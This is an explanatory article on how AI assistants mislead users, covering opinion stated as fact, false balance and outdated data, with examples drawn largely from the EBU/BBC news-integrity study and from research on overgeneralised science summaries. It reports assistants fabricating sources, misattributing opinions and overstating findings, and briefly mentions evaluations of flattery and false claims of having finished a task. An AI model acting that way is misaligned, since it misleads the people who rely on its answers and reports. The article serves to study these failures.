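# How AI models mislead: opinion stated as fact, competing views left unranked, and errors from missing or outdated data

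## How a language model produces an answer, and three ways it can mislead

A large language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to continue any passage it receives. ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini and similar assistants are built around such models, and people ask them factual questions every day, such as what a law allows, who holds an office, or whether a disease is worth worrying about. Their best-known fault is making things up, such as citing an article that nobody wrote. But they can also mislead without making anything up. They can repeat one party's opinion as fact, present contradictory views as if they had equal support, or give a wrong answer because information is missing or out of date. These problems arise partly from how a model produces an answer.

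### Predicting the next word

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* illustrates the first stage of training with the unfinished sentence "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." An untrained model fills the blank almost at random. The training program compares the guess with the word that actually follows, then adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the right word a little more likely next time. After a huge number of these corrections, "right", "around" and "back" have high probabilities and "purple" has a very low one. More precisely, the model predicts tokens, which OpenAI explains in a newer version of the page may be whole words, parts of words or punctuation marks.

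A trained model outputs a probability for each possible next token. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the answer is complete. The choice usually involves chance, so the same question can get different answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) distinguishes the probabilities a model has learned from any single text drawn from them. This distinction matters when checking answers, because one bad reply proves that a fault can occur but gives almost no idea how often it does.

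OpenAI states that its models keep no copies of the documents they learned from. Lin more carefully describes the weights as a "lossy, biased compression of the training data", from which a model can still reproduce some famous or boilerplate passages word for word. The information lost in training matters more for misleading answers than the passages copied. A person reading a claim sees where it appears, such as in a medical journal or on a joke page, and can usually find a date. The claim may also come with a speaker's name or a qualifier (a limiting word or phrase such as "may" or "in this study"). Names and qualifiers in the running text reach the model, but training does not guarantee that they stay attached to the claim. The web address and publication date often don't reach the model at all.

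Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, point out that standard training treats every document as equivalent, so a meme with the words "Tim doesn't cook anymore" counts for as much as a biography of Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. They put each document's web domain in front of its text for the first 90% of training, then used plain text for the last 10% so that the model would also work without labels. Their main model matched an ordinarily trained model that had seen 50% more text. It had also learned something about sources. It scored 60.9% on a test of common-sense questions when the address of a trivia site came before the question, and 53.6% with the address of the message board 4chan. The experiments ran once each, on models far smaller than today's assistants. They measured test scores and toxic language, and did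 not test whether such a model would name its sources more reliably. Still, developers can choose to keep source information when they prepare the data, and some now do. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a paper on an open model, describes putting a line before each training text with its content type, language, domain and source. The listed fields do not include a date.

### Fine-tuning and ratings

A model that has only been through this first stage is called a base model, and it is awkward to use. In an example from OpenAI (2023), a user who types "write a story about a princess…" into the base version of GPT-4 may get only the rest of the sentence, "…about a princess who loves horses."

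Two further kinds of training turn the model into an assistant. Fine-tuning continues the same sort of training on a smaller, chosen set of texts, typically sample answers that people have written to show what a good reply looks like. In rating-based training, the model produces answers, raters score them or choose between them, and the training program shifts the weights toward the kind of answer that rated well. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback when the raters are people, but another AI model can also do the rating. Developers still follow this broad recipe. Anthropic (2026) says its September 2026 model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, was trained on large datasets and then underwent "substantial post-training".

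The methods used in the second step change the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, so Lin rejects the idea that this step adds a filter to a neutral store of knowledge. An assistant's tone, caution and habits of naming sources or giving both sides come partly from this step. If the sample answers state claims in one smooth voice without saying whose they are, the model learns to do the same.

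This stage probably distorts how certain a model sounds more than anything else. A rater sees a finished answer and may not see the evidence behind it, so a firm, complete reply can score above an honest "nobody knows yet". *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a test of four assistants by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, quotes OpenAI researchers who argue that "training and evaluation procedures reward guessing over acknowledging uncertainty". Ratings can also become outdated. If a rater prefers an answer that names a current minister, that rating stays the same after the minister resigns and the answer becomes wrong.

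### The knowledge cutoff

Ordinary conversations do not update a model's weights once training ends, so the model has no information about events after the developer collected its training text. The knowledge cutoff is the date after which the training data contains little or nothing. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* warns users that the company's models may lack information about later events.

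People go on writing about an event for years, so the last months before a model's training data ends tend to be thinly covered. A single cutoff date doesn't show this. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the documentation page for a model released on September 1, 2026, therefore gives both the end of the training data and a "reliable knowledge cutoff", the date up to which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Fable 5.1, both dates are June 2026. For the older Claude Haiku 4.5, the reliable date is February 2025, although its training data ran to July of that year.

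New training sets also contain old text. *Dated Data* (2024) compared the cutoffs that developers reported with how recent their models' knowledge of particular resources, such as Wikipedia, was, and found large gaps for many of them. This was partly because web crawls contain much material older than the crawl itself, and partly because of problems with removing duplicates. The models in that study are long out of date, but the same thing can happen to newer ones. If a training set holds many old versions of a page and few recent ones, the model can reproduce the old information. A model's knowledge also becomes outdated while the model is in use. Anthropic has promised to keep Fable 5.1 available until at least September 2027, when its knowledge will be more than a year old.

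### Answering with web search

Assistants work around the cutoff by retrieval, which means fetching documents for the model to use. The product runs a search based on the question and adds text from some of the resulting pages to the model's input, along with the question and the earlier conversation. The model then predicts an answer from that input, as it would continue any other text. Its weights do not change, and it no longer has access to the fetched pages once they drop out of the input. Lin cites FreshQA, a test of questions about the current state of the world, on which retrieval raised GPT-4's factual accuracy by 32.6 to 49.0%.

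It also opens new places for things to go missing. The search may return an old page, the extract may leave out the date or the speaker, and the model then condenses several pages into one voice. The EBU test, which covered the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, has cases of each loss:

- A source went missing when Copilot credited a claim about climate change and the Los Angeles fires to "an analysis by ZDFheute", a German news service. The claim came from Clair Barnes, a researcher at Imperial College London.
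- On the Myanmar earthquake, the US Geological Survey's model had put a 35% probability on a death toll between 10,000 and 100,000. Gemini's answer kept only that the toll "could exceed 10,000".
- Copilot's answer on bird flu described a vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, on the strength of a BBC article from 2006.

Reviewers at the Finnish broadcaster Yle complained more generally that assistants present social media posts, think tanks and personal blogs alongside established news organisations without indicating that they differ in reliability. So a model may receive the name of a source and still not use it.

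### Misinformation, and the three failures

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is misinformation that someone spreads in order to deceive. An assistant can repeat disinformation that a propagandist planted on a website, and it can also produce misinformation from honest sources. "Misinformation" is the more suitable term for judging answers because we can tell whether an answer misleads by comparing it with the evidence, without establishing anyone's intent.

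The first of the three kinds of misleading answer states an opinion as fact without saying whose opinion it is. Copilot did this when it presented a politician's praise of NATO as a plain description of the alliance.

The second way an answer can mislead is by leaving competing views unranked when the evidence favours one of them. This is usually called false balance. For example, an answer about the cause of recent global warming might have one paragraph on greenhouse gases and one on the sun, with no indication that the evidence favours greenhouse gases. Leaving views unranked is a fault only when there is a ranking to give, and there may be none on a question that depends on people's values.

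The third failure occurs when a model's data is missing or outdated and its answer gives no sign of this. For example, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope more than a month after his death.

The EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025), a catalogue of errors drawn from the same test, treats these three problems separately. It lists opinion stated as fact under distinguishing opinion from fact, competing views left unranked under context, and outdated information under accuracy. This separation is useful because a reviewer who checks only for accuracy will tend to catch outdated information but miss the other two problems.

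### Why a source for every sentence is not enough

Requiring a citation for each claim and checking that the cited page supports it catches many errors, but some answers pass and still mislead. Copilot told a user of the Canadian broadcaster CBC that NATO had 30 members and that Sweden had not yet joined. The EBU reviewers found that it had accurately cited a CBC story from 2023. Sweden joined in 2024, and NATO had 32 members by the time of the question.

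Numbers can mislead in the same way. ChatGPT's answer to a question on climate change stated that climate change intensified 25 of 219 extreme weather events analysed in 2024. Both figures are in the cited source, so a checker who looked only for the numbers would miss the error. The scientists had enough information to investigate only 29 of the 219 events, so the 25 intensified events were 86% of those investigated, not the 11% that ChatGPT's answer implies.

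An answer about competing views can mislead even when no single sentence is at fault. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan (2026), in *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses*, observe that a reply can be factually correct and cover several viewpoints but still favour one, through how much space each argument gets, where it appears and how firmly the reply asserts it. Detecting this requires reading the whole reply, because checking sentences one at a time would miss it.

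### Where invention overlaps

The EBU uses the term "fabrication" for false statements that the assistant seems to have made up, wholly or in part, and did not take from a cited source. ChatGPT, for instance, linked to a Wikipedia article on "European Union Enlargement Goals for 2040", though neither the article nor any official policy of that name exists. Readers can detect a fabrication by looking for the source and finding none. In the three failures, the source is often real, but the answer mishandles its author, its weight or its date.

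These categories overlap. A model with no data on a question may guess, and a wrong guess is an invention caused by missing data. A model can also attribute an opinion to someone who didn't express it. Gemini, for example, listed the Swedish broadcaster SVT among the critics of Viktor Orbán, the Hungarian leader, when SVT had only reported on other people's criticism. The EBU therefore lets one answer count under several headings.

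Progress on one kind of error does not guarantee progress on another. Anthropic tests its models separately for misleading users and for making up facts. In the first test, another AI model reviewed about 4,100 simulated sessions for eight kinds of misleading behaviour, such as flattery and false claims to have finished a task. In the second, Anthropic asked factual questions on 41 subjects without letting the model look anything up. Claude Sonnet 5.5 did better than its predecessor on seven of the eight behaviours but gave slightly more wrong answers to the factual questions. The eight behaviours overlap only a little with opinion stated as fact, competing views left unranked and outdated data, but the mixed result is a good reason to distrust any single score for honesty.

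### The order of work

A reviewer who has to judge or improve an assistant's answers will save effort by working in a fixed order, and the NATO membership question shows why. The reviewer first sets the standard for a correct answer, which here is 32 members as of the day the question is asked. For a disputed question, the standard takes longer to write because it has to settle which views belong in the answer and how much weight each deserves. Without it, nobody can tell false balance from fair balance. The reviewer then checks the answer against the standard, sentence by sentence and then as a whole.

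The next step is to find the cause. A wrong member count can come from old training text or from an old page in the search results, and asking again with search switched off helps to tell which. One wrong answer is little evidence of how often the error occurs, so the rate needs to be measured over many questions and repeated runs before anyone spends money on a fix. The remedy comes last because it depends on the earlier steps. For example, newer search results would probably have corrected Copilot's count of NATO members but would not have changed the politician's praise.

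## Deciding what a correct answer would say

Deciding what counts as a correct answer takes a minute for "How many members does NATO have?" and longer for "Should taxes be increased on the wealthy?", a sample question in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public description of how its models should behave. Whether higher taxes discourage investment is an empirical question. Whether rich people ought to pay more depends on what one thinks is fair, and the present top rate depends on the country and the year. OpenAI's sample answer doesn't separate these questions. It attributes the claim about investment to "opponents", as if it were a matter of opinion, without indicating how large the effect has been.

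### Sorting a question

The reviewer therefore begins by splitting the question into parts that each have their own answer. For each part, the reviewer goes through four tests in order and stops at the first yes:

1. Could an answer that was right last year be wrong today because the fact itself has changed? If so, the part depends on the date.
2. Would informed people go on disagreeing even if they accepted all the same facts? If so, it is contested on values.
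3. Is there too little evidence to favour any answer? If so, it is unknown.
4. Do the evidence and nearly all relevant experts agree? If so, it is settled.

If the answer to all four questions is no, the part is contested on the evidence. The question about the date comes first because it is quick to check and easy to forget. The question about values comes before the one about experts because the number of experts who hold a view can't settle what people should care about.

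"Is intelligent design a scientific alternative to evolution?" is a settled question. A good answer states the conclusion as fact and gives the main reason for it. It leaves out phrases like "many scientists believe", which make a fact look like an opinion. Physics Today's *New public editor at New York Times engages the false balance conundrum* quotes a suitable example from the newspaper: "There is no credible scientific challenge to the theory of evolution". The same passage attributes to the courts the finding that intelligent design is a religious doctrine, which is also right because the courts made that ruling. The answer can still explain what supporters of intelligent design believe, as long as it makes clear how little support intelligent design has among scientists.

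Some settled questions have an answer that is neither yes nor no. Perplexity's answer to a user was that surrogacy was banned in the Czech Republic, but the EBU reviewers pointed out that Czech law neither prohibited nor permitted it. The question is settled rather than unknown because the legal position was known, and a correct answer would have explained that position.

For decades, economists have disagreed about the evidence on whether raising the minimum wage reduces employment. New Jersey raised its minimum from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour in 1992. David Card and Alan Krueger, in *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), surveyed fast-food restaurants there and in neighbouring Pennsylvania and found no loss of jobs. In a reply published in 2000, David Neumark and William Wascher used payroll records from restaurants in both states and found that New Jersey had lost jobs relative to Pennsylvania.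 An answer that reports only that economists disagree is true but nearly useless. A good answer attributes each finding and explains why they differ, which here has a lot to do with the data. It also identifies the better-supported claims where it can. For example, few economists on either side would deny that a very large rise is more likely to reduce employment than a small one.

**Contested on values.** One of OpenAI's examples from 2025 is "Should euthanasia be legal?", which the company wanted the model to answer by describing laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. In practice that means giving the strongest case for each side, such as a dying person's right to decide and the danger of pressure on people who are ill or disabled. But the question also has factual parts, such as what has happened in countries that allow euthanasia, and those still need an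 answer based on evidence. A contributor to *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, a discussion of the first edition on the forum LessWrong, argues for separating empirical claims from value judgments in this way, and for having the model tell people what follows if they value one thing or another. This is more useful than a list of pros and cons because readers can see which of their values the answer depends on.

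**Unknown.** On the evening of March 28, 2025, the day of the Myanmar earthquake, nobody knew how many people it had killed. The military government had counted 144 dead, and within a week the count passed 3,000. An answer of "144" would have had a good source but would have been badly misleading. A good answer explains that nobody knows yet, gives the count as provisional, and adds the best available estimate, such as the US Geological Survey's, with its probability. It also doesn't treat a source's silence as evidence. When a user asked whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Perplexity found nothing on the subject from the Georgian public broadcaster and concluded that, according to the broadcaster, he had not.

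Some correct answers depend on the date. In June 2025, someone asked Copilot why NASA astronauts were stuck in space. Copilot replied that they "are expected to return to Earth in February" of that year, but they had returned in March. Only the part about the astronauts' whereabouts needs a date, because the cause of the delay does not change. A good answer would have said that the episode was over and that the astronauts returned in March. When a fact may have changed since the model's latest information, the answer should give the date of that information.

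A question can also change from one kind to another, as the question of the earthquake's death toll did within days, so the reviewer's standard needs to state the date it applies to.

### Due weight and false balance

Due weight means giving each view prominence in proportion to its support. Two accounts with similar evidence should get similar space, and an even split is false balance only when the evidence clearly favours one of them.

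Journalists argued about whether to give competing views equal weight long before chatbots existed. Vanden Heuvel's *The Distorting Reality of 'False Balance' in the Media* describes a report by the BBC's governing body on science coverage, which concluded that on an issue like climate change, not all viewpoints have the same scientific substance. Editors who disagreed could reply that readers can weigh two sides for themselves.

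*When fairness is flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2021) reports three experiments in which people read arguments that climate change is not a problem, either alone or together with the evidence-based view of climate scientists. Participants then estimated how far experts agree and reported their own beliefs. The contrarian arguments lowered their estimates of expert agreement, and adding the scientists' view did not prevent this. It made no difference whether the contrarian had any expertise. Participants apparently took the presence of two sides as a sign that experts were split.

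Some participants then read a weight-of-evidence statement, which described the broader expert consensus. Among these readers the drop disappeared, and both their belief in climate change and their estimate of the consensus rose. Northwestern University's *The Dangers of 'Balanced' Climate Change Reporting* (2021) quotes the researchers advising journalists that such a statement lets fringe voices be heard without making the consensus look controversial.

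This is a reason for someone judging an assistant's answer to check that it says where the evidence points, and to worry less about whether it includes a minority view. The experiments covered one topic, and the participants read short statements, not a chatbot's replies. The statement on the evidence came after the arguments, so the results do not show whether it would work as well at the top of an answer. The results also do not support adding such a statement where no consensus exists.

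### Where the published standards differ

Several organisations have published rules that a reviewer could adopt. Under all of them, an assistant would treat the Earth's shape as a fact, but the organisations wrote them for different purposes, and the rules differ on harder questions.

Under the EBU's rules for answers about news, an assistant should attribute opinions clearly and accurately, mark any judgment of its own, and convey how much certainty a statement deserves. It should also avoid editorialising that could damage the impartiality of a broadcaster it cites. These rules mainly concern labelling, and they give no formula for how much space each view should get.

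Under Wikipedia's policy *Neutral point of view*, articles should represent significant views in proportion to their prominence in reliable published sources. How common a view is among the public or Wikipedia's editors does not count, and an article can leave out a view held by only a tiny minority.

OpenAI's 2025 edition had a similar rule that the model should divide attention according to each view's "level of acceptance and evidential support". OpenAI replaced that edition on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need judgment for situations their instructions do not address, and organises the new text around five values, including honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.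 Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and judged them similar in philosophy and practice.

Under the January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, Claude models should be as reticent as a judge or civil servant on hot-button political issues. This applies to questions on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should generally state it plainly, even if some people will not like it.

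President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) sets two principles for language models that US federal agencies buy. Under "truth-seeking", a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. Under "ideological neutrality", it must be a nonpartisan tool, and developers must not deliberately build in partisan judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The order contains no rule for how much attention a model should give each view.

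Wikipedia's rule and OpenAI's 2025 wording differ on questions where experts and the public disagree. In surveys that the Pew Research Center published in 2015, 88% of the scientists in a large American association thought genetically modified food was safe to eat, compared with 37% of American adults. Under Wikipedia's rule, the public's doubts show only what the public thinks and add nothing to the case against the food. OpenAI's wording was looser because "level of acceptance" did not specify whose acceptance, so a model could have followed it and still given the doubts considerable space.

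OpenAI's 2025 edition and Wikipedia's policy conflict more sharply on the question "Is genocide wrong?" OpenAI's edition required the model to state clearly that it is. Under Wikipedia's policy, an article should not call genocide evil in its own voice, though it may report that a named person has done so. The difference makes sense for a conversational assistant and an encyclopaedia, but a reviewer who applies Wikipedia's rule to a chatbot should know that it would stop the chatbot from calling genocide evil in its own voice.

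The standards also differ when a user asks the model to take a side. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the new Model Spec allows the model to do so when asked, and otherwise expects objectivity. A Claude model that follows Anthropic's constitution may decline to give its opinion on a political question even when asked. A user can also ask for one-sided writing. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), written before the October revision, describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, so that the user can see any shift in factual stance. The reviewer therefore needs the user's whole request, and any earlier instructions, before calling a reply slanted.

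Anthropic also tests for political slant, but its test measures equal treatment, which is a different standard from due weight. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) describes giving models 1,350 pairs of requests, each pair asking for the same task from a left-leaning and a right-leaning point of view. Another model then judged whether the two replies were equally thorough and willing. This method suits questions contested on values, but on a settled question it would wrongly give full marks to a model that defended evolution and intelligent design equally well.

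All of these documents describe what an assistant should do, so a developer's published rule is not evidence that a given answer followed it. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow its own document, partly because training can lag behind the text and cannot cover every situation.

### Who decides what is settled

Any rule that gives more room to better-supported views needs someone to judge how well each view is supported. Many researchers and editors think assistants should follow the experts' judgment. Rapp argues that people "often lack the time or skills to critically evaluate information". If an answer leaves the views unranked, readers have to rank them with less knowledge than the experts had, and the climate experiments suggest they will see a dispute where there is hardly any.

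Critics reply that experts can be wrong together. In the early 1980s, most doctors blamed stomach ulcers on stress and excess acid. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren argued that a bacterium caused many of them, and in 2005 they won a Nobel Prize for the discovery. In 1984, an assistant that ranked views by expert support would have put this view near the bottom.

Critics also object that a few companies would do the ranking. These companies answer questions for a large share of the public, so one misjudgment reaches all their users at once. OpenAI has said that training models to choose which instructions to obey by its own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Critics can make a similar case about facts. Imundo and Rapp's result gives them some support, because a short statement about what experts think changed people's beliefs, and might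 well have done so even if it had been false.

Defenders of ranking can rightly reply that "Most specialists doubt the bacterial theory" of ulcers would have been a true sentence in 1984. With a date and the specialists' reasons, it would also have helped a reader see what evidence could overturn their view. An assistant can report a consensus without guaranteeing that it is correct. Most theories that experts reject stay rejected, so a reader who follows the experts will be wrong less often than one who gives every rival theory equal credit. A developer whose model leaves views unranked is still responsible for the answer, because it influences which views appear and in what order. OpenAI's 2025 edition listed selective emphasis and omission among the ways a model can steer people.

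The critics' best reply is that who counts as "the experts" can vary. On whether to close schools in a pandemic, epidemiologists, economists and teachers may each have their own consensus, so the choice of profession largely determines the answer. Expert advice on policy also mixes findings with values. Published examples help little with such cases. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't show models or readers how to handle difficult cases.

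This reply is strong for policy questions and for fields where opinion is still changing. It is weak for evolution, where experts in every relevant field agree. A reviewer can accept the reply and still rank views by ranking only the factual parts of a question and requiring the answer to name the experts, their main evidence and the date. In doubtful cases, two people can classify the question separately before either sees the assistant's answer. If only one calls it settled, it is safer to treat it as contested on the evidence and still require the answer to state which view has more support.

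## Checking whether an answer states opinion as fact

A reviewer can sort a question into its parts to see which statements need attribution. Settled facts don't, but an opinion, a disputed claim or a tentative finding needs the name of whoever put it forward and any qualifier that person used. The reviewer has to read the source to check whether the answer kept both.

### The check, claim by claim

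1. Split the answer into claims small enough to be right or wrong on their own. "NATO, founded in 1949, is Europe's best protection" contains a date and a judgment, and only the judgment needs a name.
2. Open the source that the answer cites for each claim. If the link is missing or the page does not contain the claim, record that as a separate fault and look for the claim elsewhere.
3. Find out who makes the claim in the source. It may be the publication itself, someone it interviewed, or a third person whom the interviewee quoted. Note also whether the text is a news report, a press release, an opinion column or satire.
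4. Write the source's qualifiers next to the claim, including words like "may", figures, dates and the group of people studied.
5. Mark the attribution as kept, dropped or given to the wrong party, and note any qualifier that has gone missing.

An attribution such as "many experts" counts as dropped, because a reader cannot tell who holds the view. The EBU toolkit divides the failures a little differently, with one heading for opinions that a reader cannot recognise as opinions and another for opinions whose attribution is wrong, vague or missing. The toolkit also warns about descriptions that are true but leave out what matters. For example, Perplexity's answer to a BBC question attributed a remark about Volodymyr Zelensky's clothes to a "commentator" without mentioning that the commentator was a cousin of US Vice President JD Vance.

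Checking a single answer this way can take several hours, according to journalists who took part in the EBU study. A reviewer with less time can start with the claims a well-informed opponent would object to, which are usually superlatives, recommendations, and statements about motives or blame.

### Two answers from Copilot

Czech Radio asked Copilot what NATO does. The answer stated that membership "provides the best security guarantees in modern history" and that the alliance "is considered" good protection against outside threats. The source was an interview with Alexandr Vondra, a Czech politician and former defence minister. The first claim is a judgment that no measurement could settle, and it came from the interview, so the reviewer marks its attribution as dropped. The second claim gets the same mark because "is considered" leaves out who holds the view.

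Adding a few words to attribute the claim fixes the sentence: "Alexandr Vondra, a former Czech defence minister, says that membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history." The sentence is now accurate whether or not Vondra is right, and readers can take into account that he is a politician.

When Radio-Canada asked how President Trump calculated his tariffs, Copilot answered that the new American tariffs were equivalent to what other countries already charged, taking into account subsidies, taxes and restrictive regulations. Copilot again left out the attribution. This was the White House's account, and Radio-Canada's reviewer pointed out that several economists had refuted it. Because the account is a factual claim, a reader can also test it against trade figures. In 2024 the United States imported about $606 billion of goods from the European Union and had a goods deficit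 with it of about $236 billion, or 39% of those imports. The White House listed 39% as the rate the EU charged the United States, and announced a tariff of about half that, 20%. It had calculated the 39% from the trade balance, without adding up European tariffs or subsidies.

Adding "according to the White House" would therefore fix only part of the problem with Copilot's answer. A reader would still think it was one side's word against another's, when published numbers show how the calculation worked.

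Other answers to the same question made the opposite error. ChatGPT's reply to the Belgian broadcaster RTBF called Trump's methods "simplistic, even flawed" and cited RTBF, which had used neither word. A reviewer should mark this opinion as misattributed, even if they agree that the methods were flawed.

### Satire, and a broadcaster among the critics

An answer can name its source but not make clear what kind of source it is. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini named a Radio France segment called "Charline Explodes the Facts" and repeated a lewd joke from it about Musk's raised arm. The answer did not indicate that the segment is satire. The link beside the answer led to a video from *The Telegraph*, a British newspaper, which contained none of the material. A program that checked only for a named source would have passed the answer.

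In the same reply, Gemini claimed that the gesture was one of Musk's appeals to white supremacists and other extremists, and attributed this to a Wikipedia page. That page attributed it to "some media outlets" and cited an article in *Le Monde* that only subscribers can read. A reviewer should follow such a chain to the person or publication that makes the claim directly, and mark the attribution as dropped if the answer doesn't name that source.

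Like Gemini, Perplexity treated jokes as evidence. It linked to De Speld, a Dutch satirical site, in its answer to the Musk question, and took part of its explanation of why people hate Tesla from a satirical column.

Gemini's answer on Viktor Orbán listed "SVT and other news sources" among the Hungarian leader's critics, although SVT is a news organisation that reports on those critics. The answer's closing sentence repeated the error, with a link to the Center for American Progress, an American think tank. The answer also mentioned a "slave law" on overtime without saying who called it that. The reviewer should mark the criticism as misattributed and the law's nickname as unattributed.

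This mistake is fairly easy to search for because it tends to appear as a publisher's name followed by a verb of opinion, such as "argues", "emphasises" or "points out". When the Canadian broadcaster CBC asked Gemini about the Los Angeles fires, the answer included "CBC News emphasizes", though none of its five links went to CBC. The mark does not depend on why the model lost track of the speaker, which is a question about training and search.

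### How often journalists found the fault

These cases come from an October 2025 study by the EBU and BBC, one of the largest international tests of how assistants answer questions about the news. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions to four assistants in 14 languages, using the free versions with default settings. ChatGPT ran on GPT-4o and Gemini on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Copilot and Perplexity offered no choice of model, and the study does not identify which models they used.

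The 271 journalists who rated the answers did not know which assistant had written each one. They rated accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and editorialising, which means adding a judgment that the cited source did not make. An issue was "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader. Project teams then checked whether each significant issue had clear evidence and the right label.

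Of 2,709 rated answers, 45% had at least one significant issue. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy, which includes outdated information, at 20%, and missing context at 14%. Only 6% had a significant failure to separate opinion from fact. The four assistants differed little on this measure, although Gemini did far worse than the others overall:

| Assistant | Answers rated | Significant failure to separate opinion from fact | Lesser failure of the same kind | Any significant issue |
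|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 51 (7.5%) | 131 (19.3%) | 36% |
| Copilot | 675 | 40 (5.9%) | 100 (14.8%) | 37% |
| Gemini | 675 | 41 (6.1%) | 122 (18.1%) | 76% |
| Perplexity | 681 | 44 (6.5%) | 121 (17.8%) | 30% |

Adding the lesser failures brings the total to 650 answers, or 24%. The 6% figure probably understates the risk on political questions, because the average includes questions that leave little room for opinion, such as how many countries will host the 2026 World Cup. Editorialising was counted separately and was significant in 141 of the 2,221 answers that used or claimed to use a broadcaster's material. Some answers may have had both faults, so the two rates should not be added.

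The rate of significant failures to distinguish opinion from fact ranged from 1% to 17% across the broadcasters. Each broadcaster's set had only about 120 answers, so chance accounts for part of the spread. Differences in language, available sources and how strictly the journalists judged may account for more. The EBU gave all the journalists the same definitions and examples, but its report has no figure for how often two journalists agreed about the same answer.

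The wording of the questions may also have affected the results. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own sources where possible, and the EBU suspects this encouraged Gemini to write "according to" a broadcaster without a matching link. Ordinary users would rarely add such a request. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, since they were rating how their own journalism was treated while asking regulators to act.

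The BBC had run an earlier round alone, using answers from December 2024. In its own ratings, significant failures to separate opinion from fact fell from 12% of 362 answers to 3% of 237, or about seven answers. The share of answers with any significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. This apparent progress is uncertain because the second round used different questions, and three of the four assistants were paid versions in the first round. The 3% also comes from one English-language broadcaster, so it is weak evidence about answers in Czech or Georgian.

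The EBU (2025) said in a press release that it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no later round seems to have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still used the October 2025 figures. The rates therefore describe products of mid-2025. ChatGPT's free version had moved to GPT-5 by the time the study came out.

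### Lost qualifiers

Science summaries usually name the study but leave out its limits. *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research* (Peters and Chin-Yee, 2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. The models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2, LLaMA 3.3, DeepSeek and three versions of Claude. The texts were 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading journals, many of them medical.

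They looked for three ways in which a summary can widen a finding:

- It drops the number or group, so that a result about the patients in a trial becomes a statement about patients in general.
- It moves from past to present tense. "Did not result in significantly more" irregular heartbeats, in an abstract on coffee, became "does not significantly increase" them.
- It turns a description into advice. A procedure that "was safe and could be performed successfully" in certain patients became "a safe and effective treatment option".

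To score a model, they counted how many of its summaries contained a broad conclusion of any of these kinds and subtracted the number of original abstracts that already had one. Broad conclusions appeared in 20 of 100 medical abstracts and 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, giving an overgeneralisation rate of 45%. Depending on the wording of the request, the rate was 45 to 60% for ChatGPT-4o, 26 to 67% for DeepSeek and 56 to 73% for LLaMA 3.3. The Claude models' rates were between −1% and 20%. The negative rate was for Claude 2, whose summaries had one fewer broad conclusion than the abstracts.

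Asking for accuracy made most models worse. With an instruction not to introduce any inaccuracies, DeepSeek's rate rose from 26% to 67% and ChatGPT-4o's from 45% to 60%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was the exception, with its rate falling from 11% to 4%. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who can't stop thinking of a pink elephant once told not to, but they did not test this explanation. A reviewer therefore can't assume that an answer is more faithful because the user asked for accuracy.

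They also compared the models' summaries of the 100 articles with summaries that medical experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had 4.85 times the odds of containing a broad conclusion. That is not the same as being 4.85 times as likely, because odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. The human writers were also specialists writing for specialists, so other human writers, such as those in a university press office, might have done no better than the models.

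### Is a broader sentence an error?

Grawitch, in *AI Overgeneralizes Science*, accepts the counts but questions what they mean. An abstract in a leading medical journal is about the most cautious text that scientists write. Scientists routinely go well beyond the abstract in the article's discussion section, and readers expect a summary to include some of that interpretation. The method detects any broadening of the wording but can't distinguish exaggeration from reasonable inference.

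The published examples partly support this. The change of tense in the coffee summary would mislead hardly anyone. Another abstract described its results as "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" for preventing further heart disease, which is already close to a recommendation, but the study counted it as an error when Claude wrote that the diet "should be considered".

Other changes are harder to excuse. According to one abstract, the diabetes drug dulaglutide, given weekly at either of two doses, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 called dulaglutide "an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients. The model omitted the doses, the 26 weeks and the comparison with a placebo, and added the claim that the drug is safe.

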